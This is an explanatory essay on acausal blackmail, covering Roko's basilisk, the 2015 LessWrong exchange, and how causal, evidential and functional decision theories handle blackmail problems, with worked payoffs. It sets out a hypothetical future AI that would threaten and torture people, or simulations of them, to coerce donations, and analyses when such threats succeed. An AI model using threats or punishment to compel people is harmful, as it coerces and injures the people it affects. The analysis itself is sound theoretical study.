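# Can acausal blackmail be forced on agents by a reasoning norm, or by a known human irrationality?

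## Acausal blackmail and the two claims about it

In acausal blackmail, nobody sends the target a threat. Instead, the target works out, by thinking about some distant or future agent, that this agent would punish anyone who refused to help it. The blackmail succeeds if that thought alone makes the target give in. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. It became widely known through Roko's basilisk, an argument posted in 2010 by the user Roko on LessWrong, a community blog founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roko argued that a future artificial intelligence might punish people who had foreseen it and had not done enough to bring it about. Other LessWrong users generally rejected the argument. Whether any argument of this kind could work is a harder question, which depends on one claim about what rationality requires of the target and another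 about how human reasoning goes wrong.

### From ordinary threats to acausal ones

In everyday speech, blackmail usually means a threat to reveal something. *Blackmail / Extortion*, by Ravid and Raemon, keeps that narrow sense and uses "extortion" for the wider practice of threatening people to get something from them. Writers on decision theory mostly ignore the distinction, and "blackmail" here means any threat that an agent uses to change what someone else does. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he gave in 1959, uses the word in the same broad way and reduces the situation to a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts the result or punishes. Punishing normally leaves the threatener worse off too, so once the victim has refused, the threatener would often do better to let the matter drop. A victim who sees this has a reason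 to doubt the threat, so the threatener has to find a way to make it plausible.

A threat also differs from an offer of trade in that people known to refuse threats have less to fear from them, whereas a reputation for refusing trades makes people miss good bargains.

In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong (2010) reported a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. A stranger threatens to reveal a Countess's affair with a Baron unless she pays him. If he credibly commits to the threat, she generally pays and he reveals nothing. So even ordinary blackmail, when it works, depends on an event that does not happen. In one variant, the blackmailer is the Baron, whom the revelation would also ruin. This is the most extreme form of Ellsberg's problem.

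In acausal blackmail, the blackmailer also sends no message. LessWrong's wiki article on the basilisk explains it with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice acts now, before Bob exists, but she knows his program exactly and is certain that he will exist. Bob's program makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Bob cannot send Alice a message, but he doesn't need to, because she already knows from his program what he would do.

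All this assumes that Bob really would punish her. Suppose he considers only what his act will cause. By the time he exists, the money is either there or not, and hurting Alice cannot change that. He would therefore not bother to punish her, and Alice could see this by reading the program. Bob can threaten her only if he reasons in some other way.

### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy

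Newcomb's problem is the standard test of those other ways. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has put the million in only if it foresaw that you would take only the opaque box. The contents are already fixed when you choose.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), the rational act is the one whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Nothing you do now changes what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more, so a follower of CDT takes both. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), the rational act is the one with the highest expected value conditional on your doing it. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the expected value is $990,000 conditional on taking one box and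 $11,000 conditional on taking both, so a follower of EDT takes one. With these sums, EDT favors taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

A third family of theories is policy-based: timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky proposed; updateless decision theory (UDT), which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed from TDT; and the later functional decision theory (FDT) of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In these theories, an agent chooses the best output or policy for its decision procedure, considering the effects everywhere that something runs or predicts that procedure. This includes the predictor's forecast, so the agent takes one box.

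One-boxers end up richer, but that does not settle who is right. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) gives the standard reply for a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. Almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. According to the reply, taking both is still rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. On this view, some situations reward irrational people. Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares reject this view and judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent who has it.

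The second case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. LessWrong's article gives these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10 each | You get $0, the other gets $15 |
| You defect | You get $15, the other gets $0 | $1 each |

You gain by defecting whatever the other player does, because $15 beats $10 and $1 beats $0. If the other player is an exact copy of you, it will make the same move as you, so the only outcomes you can reach are $10 each and $1 each. CDT still recommends defecting, because your move does not cause your copy's move. EDT and the policy-based theories recommend cooperating.

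For EDT, the copy need not be exact. If the other player matches your move with probability *q*, your expected payoff is 10*q* dollars if you cooperate and *q* + 15(1 − *q*) if you defect, so EDT recommends cooperating when *q* is above 0.625. TDT requires more than a correlation. Two players can cooperate under TDT provided that both follow it and that this is common knowledge between them.

If Alice models Bob accurately, she has something like a copy of his program in her head, and this can give him a reason to punish. A policy-based Bob can treat his decision about punishing as settling both what he will do and what Alice's model predicts he will do. If the program outputs "punish people who did not pay", Alice will see that in her model and may pay. But Bob gains from the policy only if she pays when she sees it, and nothing in the case so far gives her a reason to.

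### What Roko argued

Roko put a particular AI in Bob's place. Yudkowsky had suggested that a safe superintelligence might pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what human beings would want on better reflection. Roko's post of 23 July 2010 was an attempt to turn Yudkowsky's decision theory against that goal. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the critical site RationalWiki, quotes its central passage and describes the rest. The argument runs as follows:

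1. Suppose all goes well and humanity builds a single dominant AI that acts on CEV. Each day before its arrival counts as a loss, since about 150,000 people die every day and the AI could have saved them.
2. The AI would therefore prefer that people in its past had given more money to work on existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future.
3. If it decides acausally, it can influence those people by being the kind of agent that punishes them. It may have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks and gave less than all of their disposable income. For those who had died, it could punish a simulation.
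4. People who have thought about this very possibility make the best targets, because they are the likeliest to model the AI well enough for the threat to reach them. Giving more out of fear only strengthens the AI's motive.
5. The punishment would be unjust, but a utilitarian AI, which adds up benefits and harms across everyone, would accept it for the sake of the lives it saved.

Roko saw that the result is perverse. People who ignored existential risk would enjoy a good future, while perhaps the less generous half of those who tried to reduce it would live in a hell. The post also suggested that donors could avoid punishment cheaply by buying a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to give away any winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer wins, and Roko thought that this would count as keeping the bargain. He answered "sure" when a commenter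 asked whether he was really doing this.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that would torture people for not helping to build it, but many retellings present his argument as a demand for money backed by that threat. One commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, than to increase donations. Roko replied that he was on the mob's side, and that the institute should replace CEV with something unable to use negative incentives on people who reduce existential risk. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, attributed the misreading to confusing a conditional with an argument. The conditional "If we build this AI, it will punish people who do not donate" can equally be a reason to donate or a reason not to build the AI.

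Yudkowsky, who knew of at least one person who had nightmares about the idea, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. He later explained that the version about CEV had seemed obviously wrong to him, but he worried that some unknown variant of the argument might work. The later debate has been more about this class of arguments than about Roko's own scenario.

### The exchange of October 2015

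Bensinger wrote his post after the ban had lapsed, and in the discussion below it a commenter, apparently the user V_V, defended the logic of Roko's argument. V_V listed three premises:

- (a) There will be a future AI powerful enough to torture people, even after their deaths.
- (b) Its values will rest on some form of utilitarian ethics.
- (c) It will use an "acausal" decision theory, meaning one that takes a single box in Newcomb's problem.

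V_V thought the first premise was quite speculative but granted it for the sake of argument. V_V wrote that if all three premises held, Roko's argument was "fundamentally correct". V_V also thought the premises were close to Yudkowsky's official position at the time, and so asked whether Yudkowsky was lying when he said he had not believed the argument.

Bensinger first gave four objections. An agent that can bind itself to carry out threats should also be able to bind itself to ignore them. A blackmailer would rather bluff than spend resources on punishment. Rational agents have an incentive to punish blackmail attempts, so threatening people could make an AI less likely to be built. And the Singularity Institute did not seem to have endorsed a form of utilitarianism that horribly punishes everyone who falls short of perfectly promoting human welfare.

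V_V accepted none of these objections, and answered the first, for instance, with a point about which side commits itself first. On values, V_V replied with the LessWrong slogan "Shut up and multiply", meaning that people should trust the arithmetic of harms and benefits even when it conflicts with intuition. Bensinger agreed that Yudkowsky had endorsed a principle of that sort, that two separate harms to different people are exactly twice as bad as one. But this principle is far from showing that an AI would torture donors. It does not settle how bad an act of blackmail is, or how likely it is that torturing people would ever be a superintelligent AI's best option. Premise (b) would need answers to both questions to support Roko's fifth step.

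Bensinger's other answer was about the target of the blackmail. He wrote that people do not follow any decision theory consistently, and that they sometimes give in to ordinary blackmail and sometimes resist it. If a number of people came to take acausal blackmail seriously, he wrote, presumably some would give in and some would not. He added that it would be interesting if there were an "applicable reasoning norm that forced us to give in" or else be irrational, or "some known human irrationality that made us inevitably susceptible to acausal blackmail", but he did not think Roko had given a good argument for either.

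This identifies a real gap in V_V's argument, whose premises cover only the power, values and way of deciding of Bob, the AI. Since the threat is worth making only if it changes what Alice does, the argument also needs the premise that she would give in. She might do so because she is rationally required to, or because of some weakness in her reasoning, and Bensinger's two claims correspond to these possibilities.

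V_V could fairly reply that a blackmailer does not need everyone to comply. Suppose a fraction *f* of the targets would comply, and the AI gains *g* from each of them and loses *c* by punishing each of the others. If the targets foresee the policy correctly, the AI gains overall whenever *fg* is larger than (1 − *f*)*c*. If only one target in twenty complies, this holds as long as *c* is less than a nineteenth of *g*. The mixed response that Bensinger expected could therefore be enough to give an AI a motive, which is most of what Roko needed for his conclusion about which AI to build. But a person who has just heard the argument would still have no reason to think that they ought to comply, or that they inevitably will.

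### What each claim would have to show

In a form that evidence can bear on, the two claims are these:

- The norm claim: an applicable norm of reasoning requires the target to give in, on pain of irrationality.
- The irrationality claim: a known human irrationality makes people inevitably susceptible to acausal blackmail, whatever the norms require.

The norm claim says that rationality requires compliance, which is much stronger than saying that rationality permits it. Write *C* for complying and *O* for "rationality requires". The norm claim is then *O*(*C*), meaning that every rational course of action includes complying. Permission is only ¬*O*(¬*C*), meaning that rationality does not rule out complying. If a theory allowed a target to rationally either comply or refuse, it would permit compliance without forcing it.

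It is also not enough to find one decision theory that requires giving in to the blackmail, because somebody would still have to show that the theory is correct. A commenter in the 2015 thread said that if a philosophical framework led to accepting a basilisk, that would be a reason to reject the framework. Another shared this attitude but admitted that it ignores the problem without solving it, since dissolving a paradox means showing where the reasoning went wrong. Both seem right. Someone who rejects the theory still has to explain its mistake, but agents are not obliged to follow the theory just because its critics haven't found the mistake yet.

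The norm must also be applicable to the agent. Alice knows Bob's program exactly and is certain that he will exist. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target of this kind even if they tried. A norm that applies only to agents with Alice's knowledge might therefore bind Alice without applying to any living person. Other norms have weaker conditions. A rule to maximise expected value, for instance, also applies to people who are unsure whether Bob will exist. Anyone who defends the norm claim therefore has to specify the norm and show that actual people meet its conditions.

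The word "inevitably" makes the irrationality claim a strong one. It is common knowledge that some people sometimes give in to threats, and Bensinger acknowledged this himself. But the claim requires a flaw that makes everyone, or almost everyone, who understands the threat give in, even after they have had time to reflect or take advice. A bias that moved one person in five might well be useful to a blackmailer, but it would support a different claim. The flaw must also be a known one, with independent evidence for it. A weakness postulated only to explain why the basilisk would work doesn't support the claim.

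"Susceptible" could mean frightened or compliant, but the blackmailer gains only from compliance. A person who loses a month's sleep over the basilisk but never changes what they do has suffered real harm without complying.

The two claims are independent. Alice might be obliged to pay but refuse out of stubbornness, or she might pay in a panic when no norm required it. So an experiment on what people do under threat cannot establish the norm claim, and a thought experiment about ideally rational agents cannot establish the irrationality claim.

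Bensinger was ready to grant that blackmailable agents are possible, but neither claim follows from that. A program could be written to comply whenever it concludes that some later agent would punish it for not complying. Anyone who could lead it to that conclusion could exploit it. This proves that an agent can be open to acausal blackmail, but not that the program's rule is a good one. The program is evidence about humans only if they follow the same rule and cannot stop, which is what the irrationality claim was supposed to establish.

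Agents that follow the theories that allow cooperation with a copy can carry out acausal promises and threats, but this doesn't mean they must give in to threats. Inferring that they must is a subtler version of the slip. Carrying out a threat is Bob's action and giving in is Alice's, and an agent might be capable of the first and never do the second. The LessWrong wiki article once called it "not clear" that agents following such theories can be blackmailed. A later revision correctly states that the ability to carry out threats "doesn't imply" that they can.

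Bensinger also argued that the possibility of blackmailable agents matters much less if people often rely on rules such as "never give in to blackmailers" and if following them is rational under the correct theory of rational choice. The second condition is the contested one. Bensinger acknowledged that nobody had formally shown which of the theories that do well in Newcomb's problem let agents blackmail each other.

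## What causal and evidential decision theory say about paying

Bensinger's remark was about theories that do well in Newcomb's problem, which include EDT but not CDT. A fair amount of formal work covers how both theories handle blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) applies them to three problems. In each, a wealthy AI agent plays the stock market, and an honest researcher who has the agent's source code predicts it perfectly. Soares and Fallenstein, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), wanted to show that neither theory is fit to guide a powerful AI. The problems also show what a target has to believe before either theory recommends paying.

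The theories differ in a single term. Write *K* for the facts that an act *A* cannot affect, and *u*(*K*, *A*) for the value of doing *A* when those facts hold. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, use, the value of the act is:

- EDT: Σ P(*K* | *A*) · *u*(*K*, *A*)
- CDT: Σ P(*K*) · *u*(*K*, *A*)

Only in EDT does the probability of *K* depend on the act.

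### Paying once the virus is running

In Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, during which the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher hates risk, and so releases the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

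Once the researcher's message arrives, the agent cannot undo the release of the virus. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so CDT recommends paying. The researcher released the virus because they could work this out from the agent's source code. An agent that would have refused loses nothing, because the researcher would foresee the refusal and never release the virus.

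EDT does no better. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), describe a smaller version called Mechanical Blackmail. The blackmailer starts a program that will publish information incriminating both sides, costing each $1,000,000, unless the victim wires her $1,000. Once the program is running, followers of both CDT and EDT pay. Before it started, they would have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

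So CDT and EDT require the target to give in to some threats. But these are ordinary threats in most respects. The target receives a message, and paying physically stops the virus or the program. The blackmailer uses prediction only to pick a victim.

A follower of CDT who foresees the blackmail can also avoid it by making a binding commitment to refuse before the researcher reads the source code. The commitment changes what the researcher will find there and so prevents the release. CDT recommends paying up to $100 million for such a commitment, even though making it means the agent must stop following CDT.

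Retro Blackmail closes this exit. The researcher already holds the agent's *original* source code. The agent then gets a free chance to rewire itself so that it will refuse, and only afterwards does the researcher decide whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and has to predict, from the old code, what the agent will do with it. One can think of the prediction as the behaviour of a copy that faces the same choice. The agent's losses are then:

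| | Copy rewires itself, so no virus | Copy declines, so the virus is out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent rewires itself | $0 | $150 million |
| Agent declines | $0 | $100 million |

According to CDT, the agent's choice has no effect on the copy's, so rewiring never helps and sometimes costs an extra $50 million. The agent therefore declines the offer. If it thinks the copy will decline with probability *r*, rewiring costs it 50*r* million dollars in expectation. Soares and Fallenstein point out that *r* = 1 can be consistent, depending on how one draws the causal graph, and that the agent would then pay $49 million to stop someone from rewiring it for free.

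This is the prisoner's dilemma against a copy again. Only the top left and bottom right cells can occur, and the agent's reasoning leads it to the worse one. A defender of CDT can give the two-boxers' reply, and anyone who accepts that reply in Newcomb's problem has no new reason to reject it here, though the agent loses more in this case.

### When nobody sends the threat

CDT's verdict on an acausal threat depends on where the punisher is.

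Bob exists later than Alice, and Roko's AI would exist later than us, so in such cases the target's act can causally affect what the punisher does. "Acausal" describes only how the threat reaches the target. Let *d* be the amount by which refusing, compared with complying, raises the chance of punishment, *H* the harm, and *k* the cost of complying. CDT recommends complying exactly when *dH* is larger than *k*, the same calculation people make when they decide whether to pay for parking. With the researcher's figures of $150 million for *H* and $100 million for *k*, *d* would have to be above two thirds.

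A follower of CDT therefore ought to pay if she is convinced that Bob will punish her unless she does, and if she fears the punishment more than the expense. She can be vulnerable to the basilisk without following an exotic decision theory, because only the AI has to reason acausally.

It is hard to convince the target that Bob would carry out the punishment. If Bob also followed CDT, he would not bother to punish anyone, so the target has to believe that he reasons in some other way or has a further motive. An AI might punish one person as a warning to others whose help it still needs. But Roko's AI wanted to have existed sooner, and once it exists no warning can bring that about. Its builders might program it to punish people in order to raise money, but they would have to tell the donors. That would be an ordinary threat, and the donors could refuse to fund the people making it.

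The target has less to fear than it seems, even from a policy-based AI. Such an AI has a reason to threaten only people whom the threat would influence, and a clear refusal on record is good evidence that a threat would not have influenced the target. So refusing may lead the AI to conclude that a threat was pointless, which lowers *d*. Retro Blackmail does not contradict this, because its researcher works from code written before the agent's choice. A future AI would have to reconstruct people from what they left behind, including their refusals.

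A causally isolated blackmailer, by contrast, is in a region of the universe that can never exchange a signal with ours. It cannot hurt the target, but if it predicts a refusal, it might hurt copies of the target or other people the target cares about. The target's choice cannot affect whether this happens, so *d* is zero. CDT therefore recommends ignoring the threat, however large *H* is and even if the target is certain that the threat is real.

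The distinction between these cases is less clear if the blackmailer simulates the target. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, observed that if someone simulates us to predict our actions, we cannot know whether we are in the simulation, because a simulation that knew it was one would be useless as a predictor. A target that might be running on the blackmailer's computer is not isolated from the blackmailer. CDT's recommendation then depends on the purpose of the simulation. If it is meant to punish refusers, refusing may cause the target's own suffering, and the calculation with *d*, *H* and *k* applies again. If it is meant to predict the target's choice, refusing causes the blackmailer to give up.

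The second possibility can reverse CDT's recommendation in Counterfactual Blackmail. Suppose the agent gives probability *s* to being the simulation, cares about the real agent's money, and assumes that the real agent would pay. Refusing saves $100 million if the agent is the simulation and costs an extra $50 million if it is the real agent, so CDT recommends refusing whenever *s* is above one third. The essay *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* suggests that this kind of uncertainty would make followers of both CDT and EDT choose as if they had not seen the evidence in front of them.

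### Paying for good news

CDT's indifference to an isolated punisher comes from its fixed P(*K*). EDT has no such protection, and the third problem exploits the gap.

In Evidential Blackmail, an agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The agent thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would force the executive out and cost the agent $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will not pay. The message explains all this and asks for $100 million.

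After reading the message, a follower of EDT treats its own choice as evidence about the scandal. Paying means that there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing means that there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. According to CDT, the scandal is equally likely whether or not the agent pays, so paying only wastes $100 million.

The cost of EDT's advice shows up when one compares agents over all the ways things could have gone:

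| | Scandal (0.4 percent) | No scandal (99.6 percent) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | No message, loses $150 million | Message, pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Never pays | Message, loses $150 million | No message, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

The scandal is equally likely in both rows, but the payer loses $99.6 million more on average, all of it to the researcher. Before any message came, an agent following EDT would have been willing to spend almost that much on a binding commitment to refuse. A filter that deletes the researcher's messages unread would be cheaper.

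*Functional Decision Theory* retells the problem with termites and calls it XOR Blackmail, after the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has an infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor writes to her that either the rumour is false and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and she will not pay. A follower of EDT pays. If the chance of termites is *t*, her expected loss is 1,000,000*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*) dollars, against 1,000,000*t* for somebody who refuses.

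Yudkowsky objects to calling this case blackmail because that is not what people normally mean by the word. In his version, the letter-writer mentions not having put the termites there. The objection is right, and it matters for the norm claim. A blackmailer harms those who refuse, or at least would do so, whereas the predictor does nothing to a homeowner who refuses and could not help one who pays. EDT recommends paying here because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. It does not follow that EDT recommends giving in to a punisher, since complying would have to be similarly good news about the punisher.

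### Defences of EDT

Defenders of EDT have long argued that a sophisticated follower of the theory would not buy news at all. The best-known argument is Ellery Eells's "tickle" defence. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking is evidence of the gene. Eells replied that the gene can influence a rational person's choice only through their beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps. Let *T* be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, *C* the gene and *A* the act of smoking:

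1. Given *T*, the gene makes no further difference to the act, so P(*A* | *T*, *C*) = P(*A* | *T*, ¬*C*).
2. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical. An agent who knows *T* therefore learns nothing about the gene from the act, and P(*C* | *T*, *A*) = P(*C* | *T*, ¬*A*).
3. With the evidence gone, EDT agrees with CDT, and the agent may as well smoke.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, proposed a related test called ratification. An agent should evaluate its options using the beliefs it expects to have once it has decided, and choose one that still looks best given those beliefs.

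Neither proposal gives much detail on how an agent comes to know its own final beliefs. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) models this as a feedback loop. Leaning towards an act changes the probabilities of the states, which changes how good the acts look, which changes the leaning. In Huttegger's models, EDT and CDT disagree only when a decision maker expects not to be fully effective as an agent. But Khan found that the reconciliation does not extend straightforwardly to a problem in which a traveller picks one of two cities and Death, who has predicted the choice, is probably waiting in the chosen city.

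Even if the defence works for smoking, it fails against the termite letter. The homeowner's payment is linked to the state of her house by the truth of the letter, not by a hidden cause, and her own act helps to settle which of the letter's two cases holds. Even if she knows her beliefs and desires perfectly and is nearly certain that she will pay, the letter still implies that if she refuses, she has termites. *Functional Decision Theory* makes this point and adds that ratification fails too, since she pays even if she knows that she is going to.

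The point about ratification depends on what the predictor predicts. Suppose it foresees her decision, but she might still fail to carry that decision out. Having decided to pay, she would conclude that the house was clean even if she slipped and refused, so she would prefer to refuse and keep her $1,000. Paying would therefore fail the ratification test, while refusing would pass. The letter defeats ratification only because it is about what she will actually do and comes from a predictor that never errs.

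Treutlein's observation gives EDT another way to avoid paying. Suppose the researcher in Evidential Blackmail makes the prediction by showing the message to a simulation of the agent. The simulated agent sees the message whether or not there is a scandal, so seeing it is very little evidence of one. If the agent weights each simulated and each real sighting equally, the chance of a scandal is about 0.2 percent if it pays and 0.8 percent if it refuses. If it cares about the real agent's money, it expects to lose about $100.1 million by paying and $1.2 million by refusing, so EDT recommends refusing. This works only against predictors that use simulations the agent can't tell from reality, so a researcher who instead proved a theorem about the source code would still get the money.

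A reader commenting on *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem* argued instead that blackmail is a kind of violent attack, and that attackers who hated followers of CDT could make those people poorer without refuting CDT. The comparison is not quite fair to the researcher, who doesn't care which theory the agent follows. An agent that refuses to pay is safe, whatever its reason. But the reader has a point that we shouldn't infer too much from who ends up poorer. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) notes that for almost any two theories there are cases where one of them does better on average, and describes a case involving choices over time in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

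Isaacs and Levinstein looked for a case against EDT that doesn't require an exotic predictor. In their case, John's captors privately toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before they do either, he spends two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes either red or green, with a 90 percent chance of red if the coin landed tails and a 10 percent chance if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is also red. The captors then erase his memory of the choice. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he now sees a red light.

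If John is someone who doesn't pay, the red light means that torture is 90 percent likely. If he does pay, he may have rigged this flash himself, so it is weaker evidence of torture. How much weaker depends on how one reasons about not knowing which round it is. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore add a second coin that makes one flash bright and the other dim, so that no two flashes look alike and the main views on such reasoning agree. The chance of torture is then about 86.7 percent for a payer, or 3.3 percentage points lower. Since John cares far more about torture than about a dollar, EDT recommends paying. Yet the captors torture payers exactly as often as everyone else, although payers see more red lights.

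The tickle defence does not apply here because the evidence comes from John's choice, not from any urge that precedes it. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratification requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they distrust such requirements, partly because they sometimes rule out every available option. They regard the termite letter as weaker evidence for the same charge because it depends on a predictor.

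John's case has no blackmailer who wants anything from him, so it doesn't directly show whether agents should give in to threats. It matters to the norm claim because it bears on whether EDT is a sound norm. If EDT is wrong to recommend spending money on better news about torture, the same recommendation to the target of an acausal threat would be a poor reason to comply.

### Extracting money from followers of CDT

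CDT gets both the termites and John's case right, but *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a reason not to take it as the norm. In its example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not take. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

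The buyer can take only one box, so the seller must have filled at least one of them. His probabilities for the two boxes being full therefore add up to at least 1, so he must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. Under CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50, and he buys it for $1. But the box he picks is full only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average, and EDT therefore recommends buying neither box.

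His loss becomes certain if the seller also visits him on Monday and offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. On Monday he forecasts his own Tuesday choice as an outsider would, expects to lose 25 cents, and pays the 20 cents. He could have declined both offers and lost nothing.

A buyer could escape the original scheme by tossing a coin that the seller could not predict. But CDT never requires him to do this, and the seller can arrange to empty the boxes if she sees him do it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more promising repair, in which the buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each option by whichever is worst for it. He then buys neither of the seller's boxes but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The scheme is therefore a serious problem for orthodox CDT, but it does not refute every theory that puts causation first. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*,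 Levinstein and Soares (2020) take the counterexamples on both sides as a reason to adopt a policy-based theory, under which an agent pays neither the researcher with the virus nor the one with the message.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruistic agent who is unsure which theory is right should hedge, giving a theory more weight when much more is at stake according to it. They conclude that such an agent should act on EDT even with significantly more confidence in CDT. The argument seems to apply to a causally isolated punisher, since the punishment adds nothing to the stakes of the target's choice under CDT but may add a great deal under EDT. If the argument is sound, it could give even altruists who mostly believe in CDT a reason to comply, but only if EDT recommends complying.

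### What each theory would have to add

Under CDT, the target should comply only if three things are jointly likely enough to make *dH* larger than *k*: the blackmailer is within the target's causal reach, it will punish refusers even though punishing them can no longer change what they did, and it will spare those who comply. None of these premises comes from decision theory itself. A person who had good grounds for all of them would be obliged to comply by CDT's standard, as would the victim of an ordinary extortionist when the threat is believable and the price is low enough.

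EDT's recommendation doesn't depend on causal reach, but it depends heavily on what the target already knows. The followers of EDT who pay in the cases above have all received a message. Suppose instead that there is no message, and that the blackmailer punishes refusers only if it has predicted that the target would comply. If the target refuses, the blackmailer has probably foreseen this and dropped the idea. Let *b* be the probability, given a refusal, that the blackmailer is still set on punishing. EDT recommends complying only when *bH* is larger than *k*. If the blackmailer mistakes one refuser in ten for a complier, then with the researcher's figures refusing costs $15 million in expectation and complying costs $100 million, so a follower of EDT refuses, even one who would have paid after receiving a message.

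Alice is in a worse position, because she has read Bob's program. If the program has him punish her for refusing, *b* is 1, and she should pay if the punishment is worse than paying. Her knowledge of the program replaces the message. Someone who has only heard of the basilisk has no program to read, so refusing can be favorable evidence about what the blackmailer has decided.

This is less reassuring if the blackmailer cannot tell its targets apart and threatens everyone because one in twenty will pay. A single refusal is then weak evidence about its plans, and *b* stays close to the target's prior probability of such a blackmailer. EDT would then recommend paying, as CDT would, only if there is good reason to think the blackmailer is likely, or if *H* is so enormous that even a tiny *b* is enough.

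## Theories that choose a policy in advance, and whether refusing is rational

Roko's AI has a reason to punish people only if it counts the acausal effects of its own choices. A norm obliging its target to give in might come from a theory that has her count these effects too, since she could then follow the AI's reasoning to the threat. Policy-based theories count them for both sides, but they recommend refusing in the blackmail problems their defenders have worked through. Critics object that these theories recommend refusing even when it is ruinous.

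### FDT's decision rule

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares state the theory as a formula. With one abbreviation, it is:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax*ₐ* E(*V* | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*))

- *P* is the agent's probability distribution over how the world might be.
- *G* is a graph of what depends on what, with arrows for logical dependence as well as for causation.
- *x* is what the agent has observed.
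- *a* is one of the available acts, and argmax*ₐ* picks the act for which the expression after it is largest.
- *V* is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value.
- *F*(*x*) is a variable inside the agent's own model of the world. It stands for the output of this very procedure when the inputs are *P*, *G* and *x*.
- do(…) is an operation from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph and leaves the rest alone.

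For each act, the agent imagines that its decision procedure outputs that act, works out how good the world would then be, and chooses the act with the best result.

In the same notation, CDT maximises E(*V* | do(*Act* = *a*), *Obs* = *x*). It changes the physical act and holds any earlier prediction of that act fixed. FDT changes the output of the procedure, and an accurate prediction of that output changes with it. FDT's formula also omits *Obs* = *x*. The agent's observation determines which variable it sets, *F*(letter) or *F*(no letter), but FDT does not hold fixed the fact that a letter came.

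### Mechanical Blackmail with the numbers filled in

In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer's program will cost both sides $1,000,000 unless the victim wires her $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If the victim follows FDT and has just opened the letter, the victim compares the two possible values of *F*(letter). If it is "pay", the blackmailer predicts this and starts the program, and the victim loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", the blackmailer predicts this and doesn't start the program, and the victim loses nothing. The victim therefore refuses, and would never have received the letter if the blackmailer were a perfect predictor.

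Now let the blackmailer make mistakes. If *e* is the chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average:

| Chance of error (*e*) | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | Refusing |
| 0.09 percent | $1,000 | $900 | Refusing |
| 0.11 percent | $1,000 | $1,100 | Paying |

At 0.09 percent the victim refuses even with the letter in her hand, knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose the million. (For the case where she pays, Yudkowsky and Soares print an error rate of 0.011 percent. This must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110.)

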